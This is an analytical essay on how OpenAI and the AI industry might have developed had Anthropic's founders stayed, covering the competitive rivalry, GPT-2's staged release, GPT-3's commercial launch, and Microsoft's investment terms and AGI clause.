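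One of Anthropic's first investors questioned how much difference the early backers had made. The investor wrote that the founders would have had no trouble raising money elsewhere, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start. This suggests that a lack of money would not have kept the group at OpenAI, though it doesn't rebut Ellen's account of the years there.

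The blogger Scott Siskind has answered a broader form of the acceleration argument by imagining that nobody who cared about alignment had ever founded an AI company. Computing would still have become cheaper, and someone would eventually have built large language models. Siskind guesses that the leading companies would be Google, Meta and Baidu, one to five years behind today's leaders. That is close to Ellen's "at least a few years", but the two disagree, mainly about whether such a delay would have been worth much.

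Neither estimate applies directly to a world in which the group stayed. By December 2020, GPT-3 existed and the scaling laws were public, so OpenAI kept the benefit of the group's earlier work. It lost the group's skill at running very large training projects and their judgement about what to build next. Keeping them would probably have sped OpenAI up, since it had to replace them, but by months rather than the several years that Ellen and Siskind have in mind.

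### The missing competitor would have mattered most

It is also possible that the group's influence inside OpenAI, for good or ill, was less important than the company it created by leaving:

1. If the group had stayed, Anthropic would not have existed, and no other company would have taken its place immediately.
2. OpenAI paid close attention to Anthropic and changed its plans in response.
3. It often responded by launching something sooner.

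Unlike the other views, this one doesn't depend on who would have won the arguments at OpenAI. Even if the group had lost every argument in 2021 and 2022, OpenAI would still have had one less reason to hurry.

The Reuters journalists Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang made the factual case in a June 2026 article, which ran as The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) and, with a reworded opening, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Their first sentence says that without the rivalry, the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly. Their main example is ChatGPT. After hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman ordered staff to get ChatGPT ready in about two weeks.

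The article also describes the companies reacting to each other in later years. Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them in 2024. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product, Codex, after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. OpenAI filed for a stock market listing a week after Anthropic did.

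A competitor can make a company rush even if the company doesn't worry about catastrophes. Any software firm has ordinary reasons to delay a launch, such as bugs, security holes and the embarrassment of a product that doesn't work. When a rival is about to launch something similar, a delay starts to seem harder to justify.

In 2023, one critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had sped up AI development by three to five months. The critic attributed most of this to OpenAI releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. The critic thought Anthropic mattered so much because almost nobody else was close to OpenAI at the time, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have sold the same models for longer before it needed new ones.

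A defender of building a careful AI company replied that launching a product three months early does not bring later technology forward by three months. OpenAI's researchers would have kept training GPT-4 whether or not the public had ChatGPT. Investors' enthusiasm depended partly on what the models could do, so much of the money would have come when GPT-4 appeared. Governments would also have started paying attention later, which is a disadvantage for anyone hoping for regulation. The critic answered that ChatGPT's launch was unusual because it drew in money and talent that then sped up everything else. If the defender is right, Anthropic's absence would have changed OpenAI's release dates more than the pace of its research.

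Another company might also have put OpenAI under the same competitive pressure. Google had the staff and computers to compete, and OpenAI could have lost different researchers to a different start-up. Some people think newer companies such as Elon Musk's xAI began only because the split had increased competition, while others think ChatGPT's success would have been enough to prompt them. The view is therefore strongest for late 2022, before other companies had ChatGPT to copy, and weaker for each year after that.

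Amodei agrees that a rival changes what OpenAI does, but he expects the change to be for the better. He describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices because customers and researchers prefer them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, people inside other companies pushed harder for something similar. If he is right, OpenAI would have felt less pressure to hurry without Anthropic, but it would also have had fewer safety practices to copy. To argue that the rivalry did harm overall, one would have to show that the harm from hurrying outweighed the benefit of the copied practices.

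### Which views can be true together

The four views predict different things about OpenAI's models and its products, and each fits some versions of "the group stays" better than others:

| View | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's product launches | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group restrains OpenAI | Little change | Later, or after more testing | Staying with a veto |
| The group loses | Little change | Little lasting change | Staying on existing terms; delayed departure |
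| The group speeds OpenAI up | Stronger models sooner | Earlier, unless someone holds them back | Any scenario in which its researchers stay for years |
| The missing competitor matters most | Slightly slower progress | Later, especially in 2022 | Any scenario in which no rival replaces Anthropic |

Only the first two views contradict each other directly, and both can be right about different periods. The group might have delayed a few launches in 2021, when OpenAI was small and needed its engineers, and then lost influence as the company grew. Both views can also be right about different scenarios, since a veto could have let the group stop things it couldn't have stopped with only its old titles.

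Anthropic's founders could have delayed OpenAI's launches while speeding up its research. Hao reports that in 2019 Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Suppose the group's engineers had finished a model six months earlier than OpenAI actually did, and its safety staff had then held it back for nine months. The public would have got the model three months later, although OpenAI would have had it six months sooner. Whether that counts as a slower OpenAI depends on whether the danger comes from selling a model or from building it.

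OpenAI would have been least cautious if the group had stayed and built stronger models but had no say over their release. Ellen thinks something like this had already happened with GPT-3. The situation could not have lasted indefinitely, because people who lose every argument tend to leave, and the group's engineers would probably have left with its executives.

If the group had left in 2022 or 2023, the benefit to OpenAI of having no competitor would also have been limited, because it would have faced the same kind of rival a year or two later, though perhaps a weaker one. A person who left with Amodei told Hao that the founders felt they were "on a clock", because each generation of models cost more to train and a new company would find it harder to catch up. If they had stayed two more years, they might therefore never have started Anthropic, or it might have been too small to worry Altman.

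If Anthropic's founders had stayed, their engineering could have given OpenAI better models in 2022. OpenAI could still have waited longer to sell them, because without Anthropic, no competitor would have been about to sell one first.

### The factual questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to seven questions about what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic:

1. **How much did the group change OpenAI before 2021?** If it altered decisions about releases and money, it had real power to lose. If it won only disputes about staff and publication, its titles overstate its influence.
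2. **Would Microsoft's money have overridden it?** A company that needs billions of dollars for computing power may have to sell products whoever runs research. This is also the best test of whether Altman was the obstacle or whether any chief executive would have done the same.
3. **What determined when ChatGPT came out?** The answer depends on how close OpenAI already was to launching a chatbot when the rumours about Anthropic arrived, and on whether the group would have tried to hold it back.
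4. **Why did the safety leaders who stayed at OpenAI lose?** Leike and Sutskever may have failed because they lacked allies and posts like Amodei's. If they failed in spite of having considerable power, one more senior ally might not have helped.
5. **What did the group do once it was in charge?** Anthropic's decisions show whether its founders would hold back a model when doing so cost them money or customers, and how quickly they built stronger ones.
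6. **Would the board still have fired Altman in November 2023?** With the group inside the company, directors might have acted on complaints about him sooner, or never reached that point.
7. **Could the group have stopped OpenAI's for-profit restructuring?** By 2025 it would have needed influence over directors, investors and perhaps state officials as well as over research.

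## How much the group could change before 2021

OpenAI's decisions from 2017 to 2020 are the most direct evidence of how much power the group's positions gave its members. But OpenAI sometimes did what the group wanted because its other leaders wanted the same thing. A decision is good evidence of the group's power only if someone senior would otherwise have chosen differently and the company had to give something up to go along with the group.

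### The plan to raise money from governments

In autumn 2017, Dario Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding an arms race. He suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with each other and then with the American government, which might lead to an international system for managing advanced AI.

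Brockman saw this as a chance to raise money by offering to sell AGI to governments, since Musk was pulling out and OpenAI urgently needed funds. Hagey and Jin report that when Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid destabilising the world order. Those included Russia and China, and Amodei thought the idea was close to treason.

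Roose's sources remembered the idea as coming from Brockman and Sutskever together. In Long Yue's summary, five people described an auction in which the United States and other major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it while it needed the money. Clark later compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would pay because it would be dangerous to be the one that hadn't, even though all of them would rather avoid that choice. In his email that December, Amodei wrote that the plan would make an arms race worse, could lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

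Accounts of how the plan ended differ. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz write that executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, then abandoned it later that month after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought the prospect of losing staff always weighed more with Altman than that of a war between great powers. Long Yue writes instead that OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft invested, which was not until 2019. Both accounts could be true if the staff's objections stopped the plan and Microsoft's money later removed any reason to revive it. But if Microsoft's money ended the plan, Amodei and his colleagues achieved much less.

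OpenAI and Brockman both deny that there was a serious plan for anyone to stop. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the company said that it never considered selling AGI to any country and that people had only "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Mowshowitz was convinced by the evidence that executives did take the idea seriously. They presented it at a company meeting and to a donor, which suggests they weren't joking. But Hagey and Jin also say that the idea circulated only briefly, and its supporters would have been easier to stop if they weren't strongly committed to it.

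The circumstances also favoured the objectors. OpenAI was still so small that a few resignations would have done real damage. No government had offered any money, so Brockman and Sutskever were giving up only the hope of a deal.

### The staged release of GPT-2

By early 2019 the group had a more formal way to influence OpenAI, through its policy team. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, traces the decision to withhold GPT-2 to employees who tried the model while OpenAI was developing it in 2018. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered colleagues asking whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Some told him not to release the model before that November's American elections. Around the end of the year, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and was startled by how good the model had become.

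Cameron and his colleagues worried about misuse and also wanted to set an example. AI researchers normally published their models along with their papers, so that others could check the results and build on them. The policy staff expected this to become dangerous as models improved, and thought the field should get used to withholding work before that happened. They also noticed in January 2019 that Google researchers had listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system. OpenAI had to speak first if it wanted to influence how people thought about such models.

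OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, though it sometimes wrote nonsense, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version because people could use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It also withheld the training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

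The February announcement did not promise that the larger versions would ever follow. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. It then published the model in these steps:

| Date in 2019 | Size of model | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
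| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, to help researchers detect machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divided potential misusers into amateurs with few resources, people able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which the report attributed to press coverage,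 but the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and nobody seemed to be writing code to act on it. OpenAI could not monitor governments or sophisticated criminals this way, so its findings mainly covered the first two groups.

Four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI:

- **Cornell University** tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72 per cent judged its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times, though a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07.
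- **The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism** trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that they could produce propaganda for each.
- **The University of Texas at Austin** studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.
- **The University of Oregon** developed tests for bias in what the model wrote.

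When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It said that Cornell's results had made it more willing to go ahead, because the full model was barely more convincing than the version already public. But OpenAI's new detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, and in August OpenAI had said that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. Middlebury had also shown that extremists could use the model. OpenAI released it despite these results, partly because withholding it no longer achieved much.

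By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some researchers who could have undermined the delay cooperated with it. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, and did not publish its largest version until September. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, built a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish theirs. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it took malicious users about four to seven months to get a comparable model.

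### Who supported the GPT-2 policy

The group had a large part in all this. Both Amodeis and Clark were among the seven people OpenAI credited with the February announcement, and Clark and Askell were among the report's main authors. But the other four people credited were Radford, Wu, Sutskever and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who all stayed at OpenAI when the group left. Sutskever also gave a conference talk about the release. Brockman and McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, commented on a draft of the announcement. Brockman evidently had a chance to object, though commenting on the draft doesn't necessarily mean he approved it.

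Altman's view of the GPT-2 decision is harder to establish. Hao writes that Altman agreed with Amodei's argument for scaling up quickly but holding back the result. There is no sign that the Amodeis had to overcome Altman's resistance on GPT-2, as they did when they kept Brockman off the language project.

The decision to withhold GPT-2 annoyed many researchers outside OpenAI, and some dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model, which most scientists couldn't examine (Fortune, 2025). One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, "So it's dangerous now." Another wrote that the work was ordinary for the field, so withholding it made no sense. Shevlane thinks such suspicion was hard to avoid, because a laboratory that warns that its model is dangerously capable also draws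 attention to how capable it is.

Others objected that the policy made misuse harder to prevent. Grover's lead author thought the greatest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers could not develop defences against models they could not study.

Cameron told Shevlane that the policy staff had expected a hostile reception, which suggests that they weren't just seeking applause. But the critics' charge still matters in judging the group's power, because OpenAI lost no sales by delaying GPT-2, which was not a product, and the controversy made the company better known. Hao reports that Brockman later supported an enormous GPT-3 partly to keep raising OpenAI's profile. A commercially minded executive could have supported the staged release for the same reason. The episode shows that the group could design an unusual policy and carry it out over nine months, but it is weak evidence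 that they could have imposed one on unwilling colleagues.

### GPT-3 and its first customers

OpenAI was also cautious with GPT-3 at first. It finished the model long before publishing the paper, and Cameron said it had delayed publication because of concerns about AGI. He thought the delay "doesn't really count", since it lasted only months. Even that was stressful, because another laboratory might have published first. The paper that appeared in May 2020 was deliberately dull, with page after page of graphs and a discussion of the model's weaknesses. OpenAI did not write a blog post to introduce it.

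The API undid much of this within two months. Around January 2020, OpenAI's researchers built an internal service so that more colleagues could experiment with GPT-3, and people soon realised that it might be good enough to sell. Cameron recalled that the Microsoft investment gave OpenAI "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that having a product would help its relationship with Microsoft. The researchers had wanted GPT-3 to attract little attention, but OpenAI needed potential customers to hear about it. The API opened to its first users in June. In July some of them posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code, and Shevlane found that tweets about the model rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours.

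Selling access through the API nevertheless gave OpenAI more control than it had over GPT-2. Anyone could download GPT-2, and OpenAI could only ask them to use it responsibly. GPT-3 stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could vet developers, monitor what users typed and what the model answered, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. A member of the policy team told Shevlane that the arrangement dealt with "unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI's control also lasted longer than it had with GPT-2. In February 2022, almost two years after GPT-3 appeared, nobody had published a freely available equivalent, and the largest attempt, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Shevlane attributes this mainly to the cost and difficulty of training such a large model.

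It is hard to say how much of this control OpenAI owed to the group. A company that wants to sell a model also has to stop people from downloading it free, so the policy staff and the people who wanted revenue both had reason to keep GPT-3 closed. They could still disagree over how soon to sell it and to whom. GPT-3 reached customers sooner than Amodei had intended.

Roose's reporting made public two disputes about GPT-3's first users. In one, Amodei asked Altman for a list of the customers he had approved while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately, and Altman sent it. Long Yue writes that Amodei later said he had discovered a longer list, which Altman had not mentioned. The lists may have differed for an innocent reason, such as being from different dates. Even then, Amodei had led the work on GPT-3 but had to ask Altman who was using it, and an executive with real authority over access would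 already have had the list.

The group won the other dispute. In 2020 Altman met the rapper Kanye West and suggested including him in the GPT-3 test. West had recently posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award, and Clark blocked the idea. So the policy director could overrule the chief executive about a single user, at least when that user might have embarrassed the company.

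### What the group won and lost

The table sets these cases beside the other main disputes in which the group's wishes are known:

| What the group wanted | Result | What it cost OpenAI to agree, or would have cost | Reported threat to leave | Altman's own plans at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the plan to seek money from governments (2017) | Won, if the plan was serious | Possible funding, none of it agreed | Yes, by several employees | Not clearly; the idea was Brockman's and Sutskever's |
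| Keep Brockman off the language project | Won | An unhappy co-founder | Daniela Amodei offered to give up the project | Slightly; he lobbied for Brockman |
| Release GPT-2 in stages (2019) | Won, with Sutskever's support | No sales, and some criticism | None | No |
| Protect the merge-and-assist clause from Microsoft (2019) | Lost | Possibly the $1 billion investment | None | Yes |
| Publish GPT-3 later and quietly (2020) | Won for some months | The risk that a competitor published first | None | No |
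| Keep GPT-3 from customers for longer (2020) | Lost | Its first revenue, and goodwill from Microsoft | None | Yes |
| Keep West out of the GPT-3 test (2020) | Won | One early user | None | Slightly; he made the suggestion |
| A veto over releases (2020) | Lost | Control over every future product | Yes, and they left | Yes |

The clearest difference between the group's wins and its losses is how much OpenAI stood to lose by agreeing. None of the group's clear wins took away money that OpenAI already had or was about to receive. The group lost when agreeing would have endangered the Microsoft investment, delayed the first revenue or given the safety team a permanent say over products.

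Threatening to leave helped only when the demand was small. It seems to have worked in 2017, when executives had to drop Brockman's fundraising idea, which had not yet raised any money. The threat was much more credible in December 2020, but OpenAI still refused the veto, which would have been a far bigger concession for Altman than dropping Brockman's idea.

It is hard to tell whether the group lost arguments because of cost or because of Altman's own wishes, since the most expensive decisions were also the ones he cared about most. The West episode helps a little, because Altman gave way on his own suggestion when little depended on it. This suggests that he did not insist on winning every argument and that the group lost the others mainly because of the stakes. A case in which the group asked for something expensive that Altman did not care about would strengthen the evidence, but none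 is known.

The table may also understate the group's influence. Journalists heard about these disputes because people remembered being angry about them. If Daniela Amodei's team asked for another round of testing and a manager agreed, nobody would have had much reason to mention it to a reporter five years later. Brockman's complaint about her bureaucratic processes suggests that such cases happened often enough to irritate him.

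In *staying on existing terms*, the group would probably have kept influencing who could use OpenAI's models, what checks came first and how the company presented them. It might also have delayed some releases. But when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months after announcing it, the company had nothing to sell. By the summer of 2020 it had customers and an investor to please, and the group could not keep GPT-3 off the market. The group would have needed more power than it had in 2020, or a chief executive who wanted to wait, to hold back a later product such as ChatGPT for as long as GPT-2.

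## Whether Microsoft's money would have overridden them

Microsoft had an interest in two of the disputes that the group lost before 2021, over the merge-and-assist clause and over how soon to sell GPT-3. If OpenAI needed Microsoft's money so badly that any chief executive would have accepted its terms, the group would have changed little by staying after 2020. If Altman conceded more than he had to, a stronger safety group might have reversed some of those concessions.

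### What Microsoft paid for in 2019

OpenAI's founders were looking for large sums before Altman became chief executive. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that the search began in August 2017, after OpenAI's software beat an elite human player at a video game. The founders concluded that to make further progress they would "need a big computer". Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that they discussed "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting one, including a for-profit company. Musk accepted a for-profit but wanted to control it and hold most of the economic interest.

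Microsoft was already selling OpenAI computing time at a discount, hoping for some publicity. Its executives doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but didn't want to lose it to Amazon, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). When OpenAI wanted more computing for its video-game project, Microsoft declined and OpenAI went to Google. By January 2018, a Microsoft manager was telling Altman he couldn't find anyone in the company to sponsor a bigger deal. GeekWire reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (interchangeable chips).

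Scott had changed his mind by 2019. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes how he told Nadella and Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried". He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and DeepMind were competing at games. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's turn to language models was what interested him, but Gates opposed the investment as a waste of money. In Ellen's history, a larger version of GPT-2 won Gates over shortly before the deal. Both Amodeis had helped to lead the language project that attracted Microsoft.

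Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, about 20 times what OpenAI had received in contributions the year before. Brockman wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2019) that increasingly powerful AI required "a lot of capital for computational power". The obvious way to pay for it was to build a product, he said, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to build new supercomputers together.

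The arrangement let OpenAI put off building a product only briefly. It launched the API 11 months later, and Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 the same year.

Like OpenAI's other backers, Microsoft also accepted capped returns and had no vote on how the company was managed (Fortune, 2025). Nadella testified that other investors had passed on OpenAI (Quartz, 2026). He had reason to stress Microsoft's boldness, but if he is right, OpenAI could not easily have threatened to take a better offer in 2019.

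### The dispute over mergers

Amodei was research director at the time, and Altman dealt with Microsoft. Amodei did not try to stop the investment, but he tried to influence its terms. His main concern was the merge-and-assist clause, which he had pushed OpenAI to put in its charter, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article.

Farrow and Marantz give this sequence of events, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes:

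1. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the preservation of merge-and-assist at the top.
2. Altman agreed to that demand.
3. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from any merger.
4. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed.
5. Amodei read it aloud, pointing to the text, and made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there.

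OpenAI and Microsoft announced the deal the following month. Altman told the New Yorker that he doesn't remember the confrontation.

"Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei said of the provision. That seems exaggerated, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing without anyone's permission, or lent researchers to the other project. But a merger was the most likely way to carry out the promise in full, and it now needed the consent of Microsoft, which stood to lose by it. Microsoft had a good commercial reason to want the provision. In 2019 the laboratory most likely to reach AGI before OpenAI was Google's DeepMind. Without a right to block mergers, Microsoft might have paid for years of research and then watched OpenAI hand it to the competitor Scott was worried about.

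In Roose's version, the problem was that the contract lacked a provision Amodei wanted, stating that Microsoft could not veto a future acquisition of OpenAI. Long Yue writes that Amodei did not believe Altman's statement that Microsoft had refused the provision, and thought Altman had either dropped it to get the deal done or never raised it. QbitAI adds that Altman had given Amodei the impression that the two companies had discussed it.

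If Microsoft heard the demand and refused it, its money did override the group, and a more determined negotiator would have had to choose between the clause and the computers. If Altman never asked, nobody knows what Microsoft would have accepted. Amodei could not tell which had happened because he depended on Altman to report what Microsoft said. To protect the clause, he would have needed a place in the negotiations as well as a promise from his chief executive.

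After losing this argument, he stayed for almost 18 months and accepted a promotion that November. The dispute reduced his trust in Altman, but his decision to stay shows that the group would put up with a serious defeat over Microsoft as long as it still hoped to influence the next decision.

Hao reports that some staff also feared that the access Altman had promised Microsoft would make it hard to stop a model's deployment if they found something wrong with it. This was the more practical problem, because a dispute over access could arise with every new model, while a merger would come up only if another laboratory was close to AGI.

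### From $1 billion to $13 billion

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In court, Nadella described the investments as steps in a deepening relationship. Over the three deals, Microsoft acquired an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell it too. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. It gained the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its work.

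Sources disagree about how much control this gave Microsoft. Jeremy Kahn, one of the Fortune journalists who saw documents describing the 2023 deal, wrote that "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft" until OpenAI had made enough money to repay the investment. Bove (2023) went further in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, saying that Altman's team would effectively have to hand over control. Nadella testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026).

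Both sides at the trial had reasons to slant their accounts of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, so his lawyers emphasised that power and Microsoft's witnesses played it down. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict does not settle the question.

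The powers themselves are easier to establish, and Microsoft seems to have used only some of them:

| Subject | What Microsoft held | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technology | An exclusive licence, alongside OpenAI's own right to sell | Constant; Microsoft built Copilot and other products on it |
| Computing | Exclusive supply of cloud services from 2019 | Constant; OpenAI paid Microsoft for its computing |
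| Mergers | A right to block them | None |
| Commercial decisions | A part in "major decisions" | No known case of overruling OpenAI |
| Staff inside OpenAI | 20 places, later one for every ten employees | No known effect on a release |
| The board | No vote; a non-voting observer for some months until July 2024 | Nadella objected to two possible directors in November 2023 |

Microsoft could influence OpenAI without overruling it. OpenAI's managers knew that Microsoft supplied the computers for their next model, and they could anticipate what would please it. Cameron, Shevlane's interviewee, recalled this kind of pressure in the decision to sell GPT-3. If the pressure worked that way, a list of Microsoft's vetoes would understate it.

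Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. In April 2022, while preparing to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft then became the more powerful company. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build supercomputers for both itself and OpenAI, so its own AI researchers did not get one. He called the decision a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

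This email predates ChatGPT by seven months, so Microsoft was ready to make its largest investment before OpenAI had a hit product. By early 2023, Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on its $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft therefore had much to lose if the relationship broke down, which gave OpenAI some bargaining power.

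### The clause on AGI

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI, the board could end Microsoft's access. The clause was supposed to let the nonprofit take an investor's money without giving that investor the technology that mattered most.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI clause in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. They appear to have accepted it because they did not expect it to affect them. But a merger could have happened at any time, which may be why Microsoft wanted a veto over mergers.

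The clause became weaker as AGI came to seem more likely. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed its wording over seven years:

- **2019:** OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies". The charter's definition of AGI left the board a lot of room for judgement.
- **2023:** A new agreement, which the companies did not publish, said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
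- **October 2025:** The companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or until 2030, whichever came first.
- **April 2026:** Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and now runs to 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause is dead.

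The 2023 change of definition undermined the clause's purpose most. The charter's definition would have let the board withhold a dangerously capable system before it had earned anything. After the change, the board had to wait until OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were due, and by then Microsoft would have had little reason to object.

In return for ending the clause, OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud company and a limit on its payments to Microsoft, which The Information put at $38 billion. The 2025 restructuring had removed the ceiling on Microsoft's returns and given it rights to technology developed after AGI. So OpenAI could win concessions from Microsoft, but they gave it more commercial freedom, while it lost the terms that protected its mission.

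The published terms fit two explanations. OpenAI's leaders may have cared more about selling through Amazon than about the power to withhold AGI. Or Microsoft may have been willing to give up exclusivity but not to keep a clause that could wipe out its investment, in which case other leaders would have ended up with much the same contract.

### Would any chief executive have needed the money?

The argument that Microsoft's money would have overridden the group starts from the cost of computing. Larger models need more chips, donors were not going to provide billions to buy them, and investors who provide that much want something to sell. A laboratory building the largest models therefore has to become a business, whoever runs it.

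Amodei is a poor counterexample to the first step, because he had argued for it himself. His 26-page essay "Big Blob of Compute", written in 2017, held that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. When he and his colleagues were planning Anthropic, they estimated that AGI would cost about $10 billion, as much as Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2023. That estimate was far too low. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $895 billion of computing and OpenAI to $750 billion, according to figures in Parekh (2026).

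So an OpenAI led by Amodei would have needed Microsoft or another very rich partner. He could have avoided this only by giving up on building the largest models, which neither he nor Altman wanted to do. Anthropic later took money from cloud companies too. In the *change of chief executive* scenario, OpenAI still sells its models and owes much of the proceeds to an investor.

The need for money explains why OpenAI made a deal, but not every term of it. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a cut-off at AGI in 2019, redefined it in 2023, put a panel of experts in charge of it in 2025 and dropped it in 2026. OpenAI needed capital throughout, so that need alone can't have determined the clause's terms. Bargaining power, the expected date of AGI and the negotiators' priorities must have mattered too. The group could have affected those priorities and, to some extent, the bargaining power.

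The group's enthusiasm for scale would have weakened its bargaining position. Negotiators get better terms when they are willing to walk away, but Amodei's researchers would have wanted to use the supercomputer they were threatening to refuse, and Microsoft would probably have known that.

### What a veto could have obtained from Microsoft

In *staying with a veto*, a veto that covered only OpenAI's own products would not have stopped Microsoft from releasing its own. Microsoft had a licence to sell the same technology, so it could have launched a product based on a model that OpenAI's safety team was still holding back. To prevent this, the veto would have had to cover the delivery of models to Microsoft, which meant changing the contract.

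The group's first chance to influence the terms would have been Microsoft's $2 billion investment in 2021. The group could have asked that OpenAI finish its own safety review before giving Microsoft new models, and that the ban on mergers include an exception for merge-and-assist. Microsoft had built little on OpenAI's models by then, so waiting for a review would have barely disrupted its business. The exception would have been harder to get because Google was still the company most likely to benefit from it.

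If Microsoft had refused and OpenAI had turned down the money, OpenAI would have lost some of the computing power for the model after GPT-3. That would have slowed OpenAI down, but it would have survived because it already had a product and the original investment. It would have been odd for Microsoft to risk the relationship over a review that might take a few months, so the group would probably have obtained at least the review.

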